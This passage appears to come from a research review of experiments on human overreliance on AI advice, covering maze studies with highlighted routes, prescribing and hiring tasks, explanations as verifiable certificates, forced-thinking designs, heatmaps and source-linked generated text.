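The second study tests the effect of checking effort more directly. Another 170 people saw the AI's route written as a list of moves ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. The list gives the same route as the highlighted line, but the reader has to trace it step by step. The researchers compared this group with the people who had seen highlighted routes in the first study. In both medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with the written route. An exploratory analysis found no difference between a written route and no route.

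This comparison keeps the maze, the suggestion and the content of the explanation the same, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result. It also counts against the idea that people trust an AI more just because it offers an explanation. If that effect were strong, the written route should have raised overreliance above the level with no route. However, the researchers recruited the written-route group later, so they did not randomly assign participants to the formats. The written route probably also makes an illegal move easier to miss, which would lower the detection rate as well as raise the effort of checking.

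In the third study, the researchers tested how far overreliance could fall. They used only hard mazes and added two new kinds of highlighted route. One stopped where the AI went through a wall, and the other turned blue from that point on. Sixteen people saw the first kind and fifteen saw the second, and the researchers compared them with the earlier groups. Nobody who saw the blue routes accepted a wrong suggestion.

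A result of zero from fifteen people is imprecise. Even if 18 per cent of people would accept at least one of three wrong suggestions, a sample of fifteen would include none of them about one time in twenty. A rate of exactly zero also has no finite log-odds, which is why the published estimates for this condition look so odd. The difference from no route, for example, is 41.7, with an interval from 5.1 to 153.8.

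The blue line may also have changed more than the effort of checking. A participant who has learned what blue means can see immediately that the suggestion is wrong, so she now puts the chance of error for that answer at nearly 100 per cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. This doesn't show how people behave when they only suspect an error and have to decide whether to look for it. The route that stopped at the wall had a less extreme effect. It reduced overreliance compared with no route, but its effect was not clearly different from that of the ordinary highlighted route.

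The fourth study varied the stakes by paying 114 people a bonus of $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. All the mazes were hard. The larger bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5. The people, the AI and the kind of maze were the same for both bonuses, so the change is hard to attribute to trust. An observer who saw only the one-cent half would have thought the participants more trusting than one who saw only the fifty-cent half.

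The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the decision rule. At the base rate of pay, participants earned one cent every 3 seconds. One suggestion in five was wrong in the earlier studies, so accepting without checking would lose them an average of about 0.2 cents with the one-cent bonus and 10 cents with the fifty-cent bonus, or roughly half a second and 30 seconds of pay. People who cared only about money would therefore have accepted everything for the small bonus. Yet in the first study, which had no bonus, the typical participant with a highlighted route rejected most wrong suggestions in hard mazes. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to do a decent job or protect their approval rating on the recruitment site, so they may have had more at stake than the money.

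### Skipped checks, failed checks and changing beliefs

The maze studies measured whether participants accepted wrong suggestions but did not report how often they checked. A participant who checks and misses the error therefore counts the same as one who never checks. If a participant checks a share c of the wrong suggestions and each check finds the error with probability d, she accepts 1 − cd of them. In hard mazes, the typical participant's acceptance fell from 67 to 27 per cent, so cd rose from 0.33 to 0.73. This could mean that every check succeeded and the share of suggestions checked rose from a third to almost three-quarters, or that participants always checked and the highlighted line made them more than twice as likely to find the error.

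The second possibility is quite plausible in a maze of 2,500 squares. A participant without a route might spend a minute trying to solve it, get lost and accept the AI's wrong answer after a good deal of checking. Afterwards the researchers asked participants how they had used the AI, with options such as verifying its suggestion or always choosing it. The answers would have helped to tell the two possibilities apart, but the paper doesn't report them.

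Another problem with comparing easy and harder mazes is that they differ in more than the effort needed to check the AI's answer. Six people tested the mazes beforehand without the AI. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard one only if at least one person failed. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time at every difficulty level, so it was probably worse than people on easy mazes and may have been better than many of them on hard ones. By Fok and Weld's standard, relying on an AI is appropriate when a person can expect it to outperform her. Relying on it more in hard mazes could therefore be appropriate however much effort checking takes.

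Participants' confidence in themselves may matter as much as their real ability. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) review earlier work in which the gap between people's trust in an automated system and their confidence in themselves strongly predicted whether they handed over control. They also describe visual-search experiments by Schwark and colleagues, in which participants used an aid more when a task was labelled "difficult", however difficult it really was, even though a label doesn't change how long a check takes. An aid's mistakes on easy tasks also seem to damage trust more than its mistakes on hard ones, because people notice them more. The maze participants who trained partly on easy mazes saw the AI fail on an easy one, while those in the hard condition did not.

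Comparing people who did mazes of the same size avoids most of these problems, so the results for highlighted and written routes are better evidence than the difference between easy and hard mazes. Even in these comparisons, participants' beliefs may have changed during the study. The researchers withheld feedback, but a participant who followed a highlighted line into a wall could see that the AI was wrong. At the rates above, the typical person with a highlighted route would catch about two of the three wrong suggestions in hard mazes, compared with only one for the typical person without it. By the end, those with the route might well trust the AI less. Easier checking would then have reduced overreliance partly by reducing trust, which is one of the cross-links described earlier.

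Vasconcelos and colleagues collected data that could have tested this. After the mazes, participants rated six statements such as "I can depend on the AI" and estimated its accuracy on a slider. The slider comes close to measuring the believed error chance. The paper gives no results from either. The studies therefore support the claim that an easier check reduces overreliance, but they can't show that trust stayed the same. (A fifth study measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation.)

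The team had also tried the idea on text before turning to mazes. They preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph in the easy condition and five in the hard one. They stopped both well short of the planned number of participants because the expected effects were not appearing. They thought the longer passages took hardly any more effort. In the hard condition without explanations, at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text.

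That explanation may be right, but the team proposed it after seeing the results. If five paragraphs did take much longer to check than one, the failure would be evidence against the theory. The studies didn't measure effort separately, so they can't settle the question. People who use chatbots spend more time on text than on mazes, so the two abandoned studies should lower confidence that the maze results apply to chatbot use.

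### Prescriptions and job applicants

Other experiments have made the task more complex without finding more overreliance. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. In most of the cases, software warned of prescribing errors. Simple cases contained six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and complex ones contained seventeen, including eight medicines. In every case, one medicine was unsafe for the patient. In some cases, the software failed to flag it and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine instead. The researchers told the students to always double-check the alerts against a built-in drug reference.

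When the software was wrong, 79 per cent of participants missed the unsafe medicine in simple cases and 75 per cent in complex ones. The false alarm led 69 per cent to leave out the safe medicine in simple cases and 64 per cent in complex ones. Errors were less common in the complex cases, the opposite of what one would expect if complexity discouraged checking, but neither difference was statistically significant.

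The result is weak evidence against an effect of the effort of checking, mainly because the complex cases may not have been much harder. Without software, participants missed the unsafe medicine in 46 per cent of simple cases and 48 per cent of complex ones. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their ability to test the effect of complexity.

The extra information also may not have made every check longer. A false alarm linked directly to the reference entry for one medicine, so looking it up took about as many clicks in either kind of case, though there were more patient details to compare it with. Finding an error the software had missed could take longer, because it could mean looking up eight medicines instead of three. The lack of an effect on these errors is a bigger problem for the idea that people skip checks because they take too much effort. But the researchers counted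 errors, not lookups, and they cite earlier studies in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice.

They contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that varied how much effort each look took. Participants monitored a system using either gauges with the critical range marked or raw numbers, for which they had to remember the critical values. They did worse with the numbers. As with the written maze routes, the harder display could have led people to look less often, or to miss more when they did look.

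Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, directly recorded how people checked a dashboard's ratings of job applicants. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to use the dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages, and the software logged the time, clicks and page visits at every level of the dashboard.

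Participants who checked more tended to choose better. The correlation between the number of detailed pages they opened and the number of suitable applicants they picked was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Careful people may both check more and choose better, so the correlation doesn't show how much checking helped.

The experiment varied the instructions and the way the dashboard summarised its ratings, but not how long a check took. Some participants read a warning that similar systems make errors and that they should verify the ratings. For the first job, they opened an average of about 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second job, they differed from the control group only in how much they looked at transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. The two groups differed significantly on 4 of 18 measures of checking, and the warned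 group did not make better choices. Reminding other participants that they were legally responsible for the decision had no detectable effect on checking.

The warning probably made participants think errors were more likely, while opening a page took the same effort as before. If so, the experiment is modest evidence that differences in checking depend on trust and not only on effort. However, the warning also told people to check, so some may have just followed the instruction.

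Its records also show that different measures of checking can give conflicting results. For the first job, the warned group opened more of the detailed pages but spent an average of 121 seconds on the applicants' main pages, compared with 234 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a researcher who had recorded only that time might have concluded that the warning reduced checking. Participants who saw a single matching score for each applicant also spent less time on the opening overview than those who saw three separate ratings, but they may have had less to read there, and they looked at the other pages about as much.

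### Designing a test of checking cost

A cleaner experiment would keep the question, the AI's answer and the evidence the same and change only how long it takes to reach the evidence. Suppose participants use a chatbot to answer questions about company reports, and can click a button to open the passage behind each answer. The passage appears after 5 seconds for some answers and after 60 for others. Because the passage is the same, a completed check should be about equally likely to find an error at either delay, unlike with the highlighted and written routes. Participants need to know the delay before they decide whether to click, or it can't affect their decision.

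The payment should make checking worthwhile when the delay is short but not when it is long. With the maze studies' base pay, a fifty-cent bonus and one answer in five wrong, a check is worth at most about 30 seconds of a participant's time, even if it catches every error and the passage supplies the correction. A 5-second delay is below that limit and a 60-second delay is above it. The calculation won't fit every participant, because some will value their time differently and others will check out of pride or curiosity, but it helps to avoid a design in which nearly everyone checks or nobody does.

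Waiting is only one way to make checking harder, and participants can look at their phones while a page loads. A researcher could instead vary the mental effort of checking by placing the key sentence in either a short extract or a long report. This would be more realistic, but readers might skim the report, as they did with the Wikipedia passages, or miss the sentence.

The effort of checking is therefore worth measuring separately. One extra group could be told to check every answer, which would show how long a check takes and how often it finds an error in each condition. Another could do the task without the AI, to show how much work it takes to produce an answer. If checking a long report took only a few seconds more than checking an extract, the researchers would know before the main study that they had failed to make checking much harder.

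The main study should log every check, including checks of correct answers. The 85 people in each hard-maze condition faced 255 wrong suggestions in total, and only those could reveal overreliance. A log of checks would have given 1,275 observations from the same people. The log should record when a participant opens the evidence, how long she stays, whether she gives up before it appears, and whether she then accepts the answer, corrects it or drops it. Some checks leave no trace, such as following a line through a maze by eye. Bahner and colleagues made checks recordable in their spacecraft simulation by hiding each reading until the participant clicked on it, though the click makes checking slightly more work.

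To find out whether belief stayed the same, researchers can ask participants, before showing them the delay, how likely an answer is to be wrong. If researchers choose the delay at random for each answer, instead of giving each person only one delay, what a participant learns from earlier errors affects her later decisions at both delays. Asking about errors may itself prompt people to check, so a random half of the participants should do the task without the question. The question should be only about belief. Kupfer and colleagues tested their warning by asking whether people had checked the ratings because they knew that errors might occur, which mixes the belief with the behaviour it is meant to explain.

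Researchers who tell participants how accurate the AI is still need to ask them how accurate they believe it is. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants heard that an automated system was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, although it was 75 per cent reliable for all of them. Those who heard 60 or 75 underestimated its reliability, and those who heard 90 were closer to the truth. A non-significant difference in belief between conditions is not enough to show that belief was the same, because, as with the easy mazes, the estimate may be too imprecise to reveal a difference. The interval around the estimate should be narrow enough to rule out a difference that would matter for the decision to check.

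Finally, researchers should decide in advance which participants to exclude, because rules meant to exclude inattentive people can also exclude those who rely on the AI most. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had 36 students sort shapes with an automated aid. They dropped four whose accuracy on difficult shapes fell below 50 per cent when the more reliable aid was wrong, taking this as a sign that they were not actively doing the task. That may be reasonable in a study of how efficiently people process information, but for a study of checking it matters that those four may have decided that looking closely was not worth the effort.

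## When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Highlighted routes helped people catch wrong suggestions in large mazes, but in most earlier experiments explanations didn't help people catch errors. Participants who saw an AI's reasons accepted its wrong answers about as often as those who saw only the answer, and sometimes more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe two common interpretations of this result. One is that people trust an answer more when it comes with any explanation, whatever the explanation contains. The other is that explanations anchor people, who settle on the answer they see first and adjust too little. Both interpretations attribute the problem to the user's judgement, and may overlook the simpler possibility that the explanations took so long to check that they didn't make errors easier to find.

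### Beer reviews and law school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran one of the larger of these experiments, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They noticed that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations used AIs much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people follow the AI, including blind trust, would then raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. This left room for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together get more answers right than either does alone.

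They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Two involved judging whether reviews were mostly positive or negative, one with beer reviews and the other with book reviews. The third used logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the 50 reviews in each set right, and 65 per cent of the 20 LSAT questions. People working alone in pilot studies got 87 per cent of the beer reviews, 85 per cent of the book reviews and 67 per cent of the LSAT questions right.

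About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For LSAT questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences that one of the researchers had written or condensed from a preparation book. Participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after every item whether they had been right. In the review tasks, they also earned a bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

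On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right in the main study. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89 per cent, better than either the AI or people alone. Those who also saw highlights for the AI's answer got 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other tasks either. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out.

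The book reviews were an exception. Highlights supporting the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy by 5 per cent on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that these mistakes were so easy to spot that participants learned to rely on the AI less. But the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven in the LSAT questions, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones, so a couple of unusual reviews could account for much of the difference between the beer and book results.

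Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that, in experiments like this one, studying the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. An LSAT question took participants about a minute, and nobody can judge a two-sentence argument for an answer without reading the question it refers to. Reviews took about 17 seconds. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article about the maze research, suggests that people can do such an easy task just as well themselves. A highlighted phrase shows that a review contains some praise, but people still have to do the task of reading the rest to find out whether the writer took it back.

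Participants' accounts fit this reply. Bansal and colleagues asked them how they had used the AI's information and coded a sample of the answers. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 17 per cent in the review tasks said they had used them to validate the AI's decisions, compared with 2 per cent in the LSAT task. The researchers suggest that an LSAT explanation takes more effort to verify. These are small numbers, 17 people in all. Another 29 said they had used the highlights to skim the reviews. Highlights that help people skim reduce the effort of producing an answer as well as the effort of checking one, so the ratio between the two may not change.

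The reply explains why explanations might make no difference, but not why they would make people *worse* at catching errors, as they seemed to for beer reviews and LSAT questions. For that, an explanation has to change something besides the effort of checking, and in the decision rule it can also change p, the user's estimate of the chance of error. A convincing argument that is no easier to check lowers p, so p falls below the checking threshold for more users, who then accept wrong answers. The older readings and the newer one are therefore compatible, since the effort of checking may have kept the explanations from helping while their persuasiveness did some harm.

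*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes the review data to estimate how much an explanation could add to the information people already use in their decisions. The estimate was close to zero for every kind of highlight except those for the AI's answer on book reviews, the same condition in which Bansal and colleagues saw an improvement on the AI's mistakes. Another possible reason the other highlights failed is that they only repeated what participants had already taken in from the text.

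### Explanations as certificates

Fok and Weld, who were both on Bansal's team, argue more generally that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. Whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer matters much less for a single decision. A complete list of a large model's weights is faithful but useless for checking the answer, while a justification the AI wrote afterwards can be very useful if the reader can check it.

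They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is extra information that makes a solution quick to confirm. Suppose 20 points are joined by 40 lines, and the problem is to colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. There are 3<sup>20</sup> ways to colour them, or about 3.5 billion, and for large networks every known method can take impractically long. But if someone proposes a colouring, you can check it by looking at each of the 40 lines.

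A highlighted route does the same for a maze, although mazes aren't hard in the way that colouring is, because a computer can solve even a large one quickly. But what matters for a human user is how long she would need to solve the maze or check the route herself.

A flawed certificate doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. If a colouring has a clash, the network may still be colourable another way, and if a highlighted route goes through a wall, a legal route may still exist. A user who finds the error may have to solve the maze herself to learn whether the answer is right. The explanation has reduced V, the effort of checking, but not R, the effort of repair. If the AI's answer is that no route exists, it has no route to highlight. It could shade every square that can be reached from the start, but the user would then have to inspect the whole edge of the shaded area for gaps.

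Even an AI that is usually wrong can improve people's accuracy if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time and whose explanations always show whether it is right. Someone who gets 80 per cent right alone would reach 82 per cent, and someone who gets 50 per cent right alone would reach 55 per cent. Their example leaves out time. The user has to check every suggestion and still sort nine in ten images herself, so she saves time only if checking a suggestion takes less than a tenth as long as sorting an image.

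Predictions of recidivism, meaning whether a defendant will reoffend, are very different from mazes. The usual explanation lists the features that weighed most in the prediction, such as age and earlier arrests. A judge can confirm in a minute that the defendant is 22 and has three arrests. This shows that the AI had the right facts, but not that he will reoffend, which depends partly on things nobody has recorded and some that haven't happened yet. Studying the list for longer wouldn't help. Because the check would catch almost no wrong predictions, it may not be worth even a minute.

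Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader check an answer. Fok and Weld give two examples in which an AI highlights a passage of text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source naming Ulm is conclusive evidence of where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't establish that a review is positive, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

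A list of features can still reveal an obvious mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are too rare to help much, since an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons and is sometimes right for bad ones. But the example is a problem for the word "only" in their thesis, because the highlighted mark is useful without making the scan quicker to read. It raises the estimated chance that the AI is wrong about that scan, and a radiologist with limited time can use that estimate to decide which scans to read closely.

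### Sorting the published studies

Fok and Weld support their thesis with a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the human-AI team outperformed both the human and the AI alone. The counts are:

| Explanation enabled verification | Team did not beat both | Team beat both, but also did so without explanations | Team beat both |
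|---|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Two of the three results in the middle column are from Bansal and colleagues. If five successes fell at random among 29 results, they would land on exactly the five verifiable ones about once in 119,000 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. The sorting is a more serious concern, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves while able to see the published outcomes. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, while the table allows only yes or no.

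Some of their choices could have gone the other way. Two of the studies asked multiple-choice questions about long texts. The table marks the written rationales in one as not enabling verification and the interactive rationales in the other as enabling it. A conversation may well make checking easier, but a rater who had seen only the designs might have classified both the same way. The outcomes are also open to dispute. The table lists the team in a trivia study as doing better than either partner alone, but Bansal and colleagues had listed the same study among those where the team did worse than the AI would have alone. They also noted that the study didn't report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used.

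The five successes also involved different tasks from the failures. All five used mazes or questions with a definite answer, while many of the 21 failures involved predicting things like income, fraud or reoffending. Psychologists who study groups have found that a group can solve problems like maths puzzles if just one member has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. The successes may therefore be due more to the tasks, in which people can recognise a right answer, than to the explanations.

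The table is good evidence that explanations seldom help with predictions about people, but much weaker evidence that verifiability is the reason. The comparison between highlighted and written routes through the same mazes tests that more directly.

### Full and partial explanations

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), De Jong and colleagues also varied the explanation while keeping the task the same. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The researchers hoped partial explanations would get people to engage with the suggestion.

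Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the main benefit had come from the effort of filling in gaps, partial explanations should have reduced it most. We would expect the observed order if each additional piece of explanation made the suggestion easier to check, though confirming that would require data on checking times.

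The result also fits Fok and Weld's guess that highlighting 90 per cent of a maze route would reduce the effort of checking enough to be useful. They were more doubtful about shortest paths. If an AI said which of three exits was nearest and drew only the route to that exit, they expected this not to help, because the user would still have to find the routes to the other two. They thought that showing the shortest routes to all three would help. The user could then compare the three lengths, but couldn't be sure that the AI hadn't missed a shorter route. If de Jong and colleagues are right that explanations helped people with shortest paths, an explanation can be useful even when it doesn't let the user fully verify the answer.

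### Making acceptance slower

Researchers have also tried to reduce overreliance by making people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by listing the ingredients it had recognised and estimating carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity.

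Some participants saw all this immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. These ways of forcing people to think significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, although participants still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals they would have got right alone.

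The designs made the suggestion slower to accept but no easier to check, since the explanation was the same. *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, a dissertation on this approach, describes ordinary AI advice as something users can adopt "with minimal effort". A forced wait removes part of that advantage. In the design where participants decided first, they had already done the work before they saw the AI's suggestion, so accepting it saved them no effort.

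The earlier worked example shows how this differs from making checks quicker. The user puts the chance of an error at 8 per cent and accepts the answer when a check takes 27 minutes. If she also has to wait 10 minutes for the AI's answer, accepting it takes 34 minutes on average and checking it takes 41.6, so she does the work herself in 30. She no longer overrelies on the AI, but she also loses its correct answers. If an explanation had instead cut the check to 3 minutes, she would have checked the AI's answers and kept the correct ones.

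Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the forced-thinking designs in the meal experiment also reduced reliance on correct suggestions, and that participants did not do significantly better than people without an AI. Buçinca and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. Their explanation overlaps with the cost account, since both assume that people avoid evaluating every explanation because it takes so much effort.

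Participants overrelied least in the designs that they found hardest, liked least and trusted least. If overreliance and trust ratings both fall after a company adds a delay, the delay could have caused both, so the result doesn't show that lower trust made users more careful. The designs also worked better for people with a high need for cognition, or motivation to think hard. De Jong and colleagues likewise found that such people gained more from explanations. The benefits may also fade, since people who face the same 30-second wait every day may learn to answer email during it. According to de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, researchers have mostly tested forced thinking within single sessions.

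### Heatmaps that help and heatmaps that don't

Experiments with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's answer, have since produced mixed evidence for the verifiability thesis. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, asked 34 people in a laboratory to identify objects in noisy photographs. For each picture, participants chose one of four options alone, then chose again after seeing the AI's answer, with or without a heatmap. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time. Electrodes on the scalp measured how much mental work each picture took.

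With pictures that took little mental work, people relied on the AI appropriately, and person and AI together did better than either alone. With demanding pictures, overreliance was much more common. Heatmaps had no significant effect on either. A sample of 34 could miss a modest effect, but the result is what Fok and Weld would expect. A heatmap shows where the AI found its evidence, but a person who can't make out the animal can't tell whether the coloured patch is an ear. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports a related online experiment.

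This experiment also suggests that the effort of checking doesn't fully explain overreliance. Participants had six seconds for each choice and had already answered once alone, so accepting the AI's suggestion didn't save them any time. They probably overrelied on the AI for the demanding pictures because they couldn't check its suggestions, however hard they tried. In Zhang's thesis, people were also particularly prone to overrely after repeated interactions with an AI, which looks more like growing trust than a change in effort.

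Heatmaps did improve performance in the two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). In one, factory workers looked for defective electronic products, and in the other, radiologists looked for lung lesions. Everyone saw the AI's score, and some also saw a heatmap. The improvement doesn't necessarily mean they achieved complementary performance, because people can do better with a heatmap than with only a score and still do worse than the AI alone.

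The researchers describe their heatmap as letting users verify the AI's prediction, and for this task they may be right. A worker who knows what a bad solder joint looks like can check the highlighted spot for one. If the heatmap does allow verification, the improvement is consistent with the thesis, even though Fok and Weld's table classes similar maps over photographs as not enabling verification. But nobody could have predicted the experiment's result from the type of explanation.

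In other cases, it is hard to tell whether people did better because checking was easier or because they were made to think. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a design that encourages clinicians to try to verify an AI's reading of a chest X-ray before accepting it. The design outperformed the other kinds of AI help in the study, but encouraging clinicians to verify can help even if it doesn't make verifying easier.

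Verifiable explanations also don't help people who ignore them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find that participants often spent little time on the explanations. According to Cau (2025), the evidence on whether feature-based explanations reduce overreliance is inconclusive, and studies of this kind rarely measure participants' mental effort. Without such measurements, researchers can only guess whether an explanation made checking easier.

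### Timing correct verdicts

A designer can test whether explanations make answers easier to check by collecting outputs she knows to be right or wrong and paying people to say which are which. One group sees each output with its explanation, and the other sees it without. She compares how long the two groups take and how often their verdicts are correct, separately for right and wrong outputs. Because participants judge every output, the results measure the effort of checking and don't depend on whether participants would have chosen to check.

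Time alone can be very misleading. The following invented results compare two explanations for an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time:

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on right outputs | 60 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Correct verdicts on right outputs | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Time on wrong outputs | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Correct verdicts on wrong outputs | 80% | 85% | 20% |
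| Average time divided by detection rate | 75 s | 22 s | 95 s |

Both explanations cut the average checking time from 60 seconds to 19, but A helps people find errors, while B leads them to believe that nearly every answer is right. The level of doubt at which checking becomes worthwhile depends on the checking time divided by the detection rate. A makes that threshold much lower, and B makes it higher than it would be with no explanation. A designer who looked only at correct outputs would slightly prefer B. Averaging the time over correct verdicts alone would also make B look better than it is, because it would leave out the four in five errors that people missed.

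The outputs should include the AI's real mistakes, with the explanations it gave for them. In the maze studies, every wrong suggestion came with a route through a wall, but a real AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. The test also needs some right answers with faulty explanations, because users may reject those answers and redo correct work. And it needs many more wrong outputs than the seven or eight in Bansal's tasks, or a few unusual items could decide the result.

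When timing checks, different people should judge a given output with and without the explanation. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), which includes a study of checking claims against non-disclosure agreements, instead has each participant make a first guess from the AI's prediction, to isolate what the explanation adds. This is a sensible way to see whether an explanation changes people's minds, but it would distort the timing, because someone who has already read the agreement needs much less time to judge an explanation of it.

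## Making generated text and code easier to check

A chatbot's summary of a dozen papers may contain thirty separate claims, and nothing on the page shows which are wrong, whereas a wrong route through a maze visibly crosses a wall. If each claim takes two minutes to check, the summary takes an hour. Longer answers also give users more reason to check, because they are more likely to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in thirty is 26 per cent.

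Some of that work is finding the sources. In a test described in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), four language models supplied references for 144 claims, and software looked the references up in two databases of academic papers. It marked between 36 and 61 per cent of them "unresolved", meaning that it couldn't determine whether they existed or were fabricated. A user has to search for these references by hand, and failing to find one doesn't quite prove that it doesn't exist.

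A reader checking generated code has to work out what it does. Twenty lines can look right and still fail on one kind of input, and running them helps only if the reader can recognise a wrong result. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) point out in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* that scientists often write code to explore data or simulate things they can't observe, so they don't know beforehand what the correct result looks like.

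### Linking claims to their sources

Suppose a language model writes up a basketball game from a large table of official statistics. To check its claim that a player scored 30 points, a reader has to find that number in the table. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues have the model write the name of a table cell instead of the number. Ordinary software then fills in the value and keeps the link, so a reader can hover over the 30 to see which cell it came from. The software can't miscopy a number, but the model can still name the wrong cell or write a false sentence around a correct figure.

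Adding the links afterwards is much less accurate. When the researchers searched the table for each number in the text, they found the right cell 35 to 46 per cent of the time, presumably because the same number often appears in several cells. The model's own references were right more than 99 per cent of the time.

To test whether the links help readers, the researchers recruited 60 people online. Each person judged four game summaries, two with links and two without, and earned a reward for correct verdicts. Each summary had a 50 per cent chance of containing an error, which the researchers had made by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by at most two. With the links, participants took 20 per cent less time and were just as likely to find the errors. They also felt 5 per cent more confident and found the task 14 per cent easier.

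The way the researchers made the errors may have limited how much the links could help readers find them. A swapped number always matches the cell it comes from, so readers can't catch the error by comparing the two. They have to notice that the cell records, say, rebounds when the sentence is about assists.

Participants in this study had to check every summary, so it doesn't show whether people would choose to. They also didn't rate their trust in the model. In the earlier worked example, a 20 per cent time saving would shorten the 27-minute check to 21.6 minutes. Checking would then beat accepting the answer when the chance of an error is above 8.9 per cent, rather than 11.1 per cent, and redoing the work would beat checking only above 14.7 per cent. The user who puts the chance at 8 per cent would still accept the answer without checking, as before.

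Links can also make reasoning faster to check. In *HoT* (2025), models highlighted the facts in their answers to arithmetic and reading questions. People judged 240 answers, half of them highlighted. They took 47 seconds on average to judge a highlighted answer, nearly 25 per cent faster than the others. The paper also cites findings that search engines and language models often give misleading citations, which lead users to trust wrong answers.

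When the source is an article rather than a table, a model can quote it word for word instead of citing a cell. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well models support medical claims with such quotations. Software can instantly confirm that a quotation appears in the source. Someone still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, but a busy clinician can do that by reading a few lines instead of the whole article.

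A more detailed link between an answer and its sources doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a model's answer and the source papers into single claims, matches them, and marks both the claims the papers don't support and the points the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to edit a 300-word model-written text about Mars exploration. They edited another text with a simpler interface, which already opened the exact source passage when they clicked on a citation.

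With the detailed interface, average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants kept about as much of the model's text. The similarity between the draft and their final version, where 1 means no edits, was 0.73 with the simple interface and 0.75 with the detailed one. The amount of text people kept therefore didn't reflect their lower trust. One participant wrote, "I didn't believe everything it was telling me was accurate", but thought it was close enough for the task.

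People who trusted the model more also edited less when they used the simple interface, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.06 for the detailed one. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, but they suggest that the tool can affect how well reliance reflects trust.

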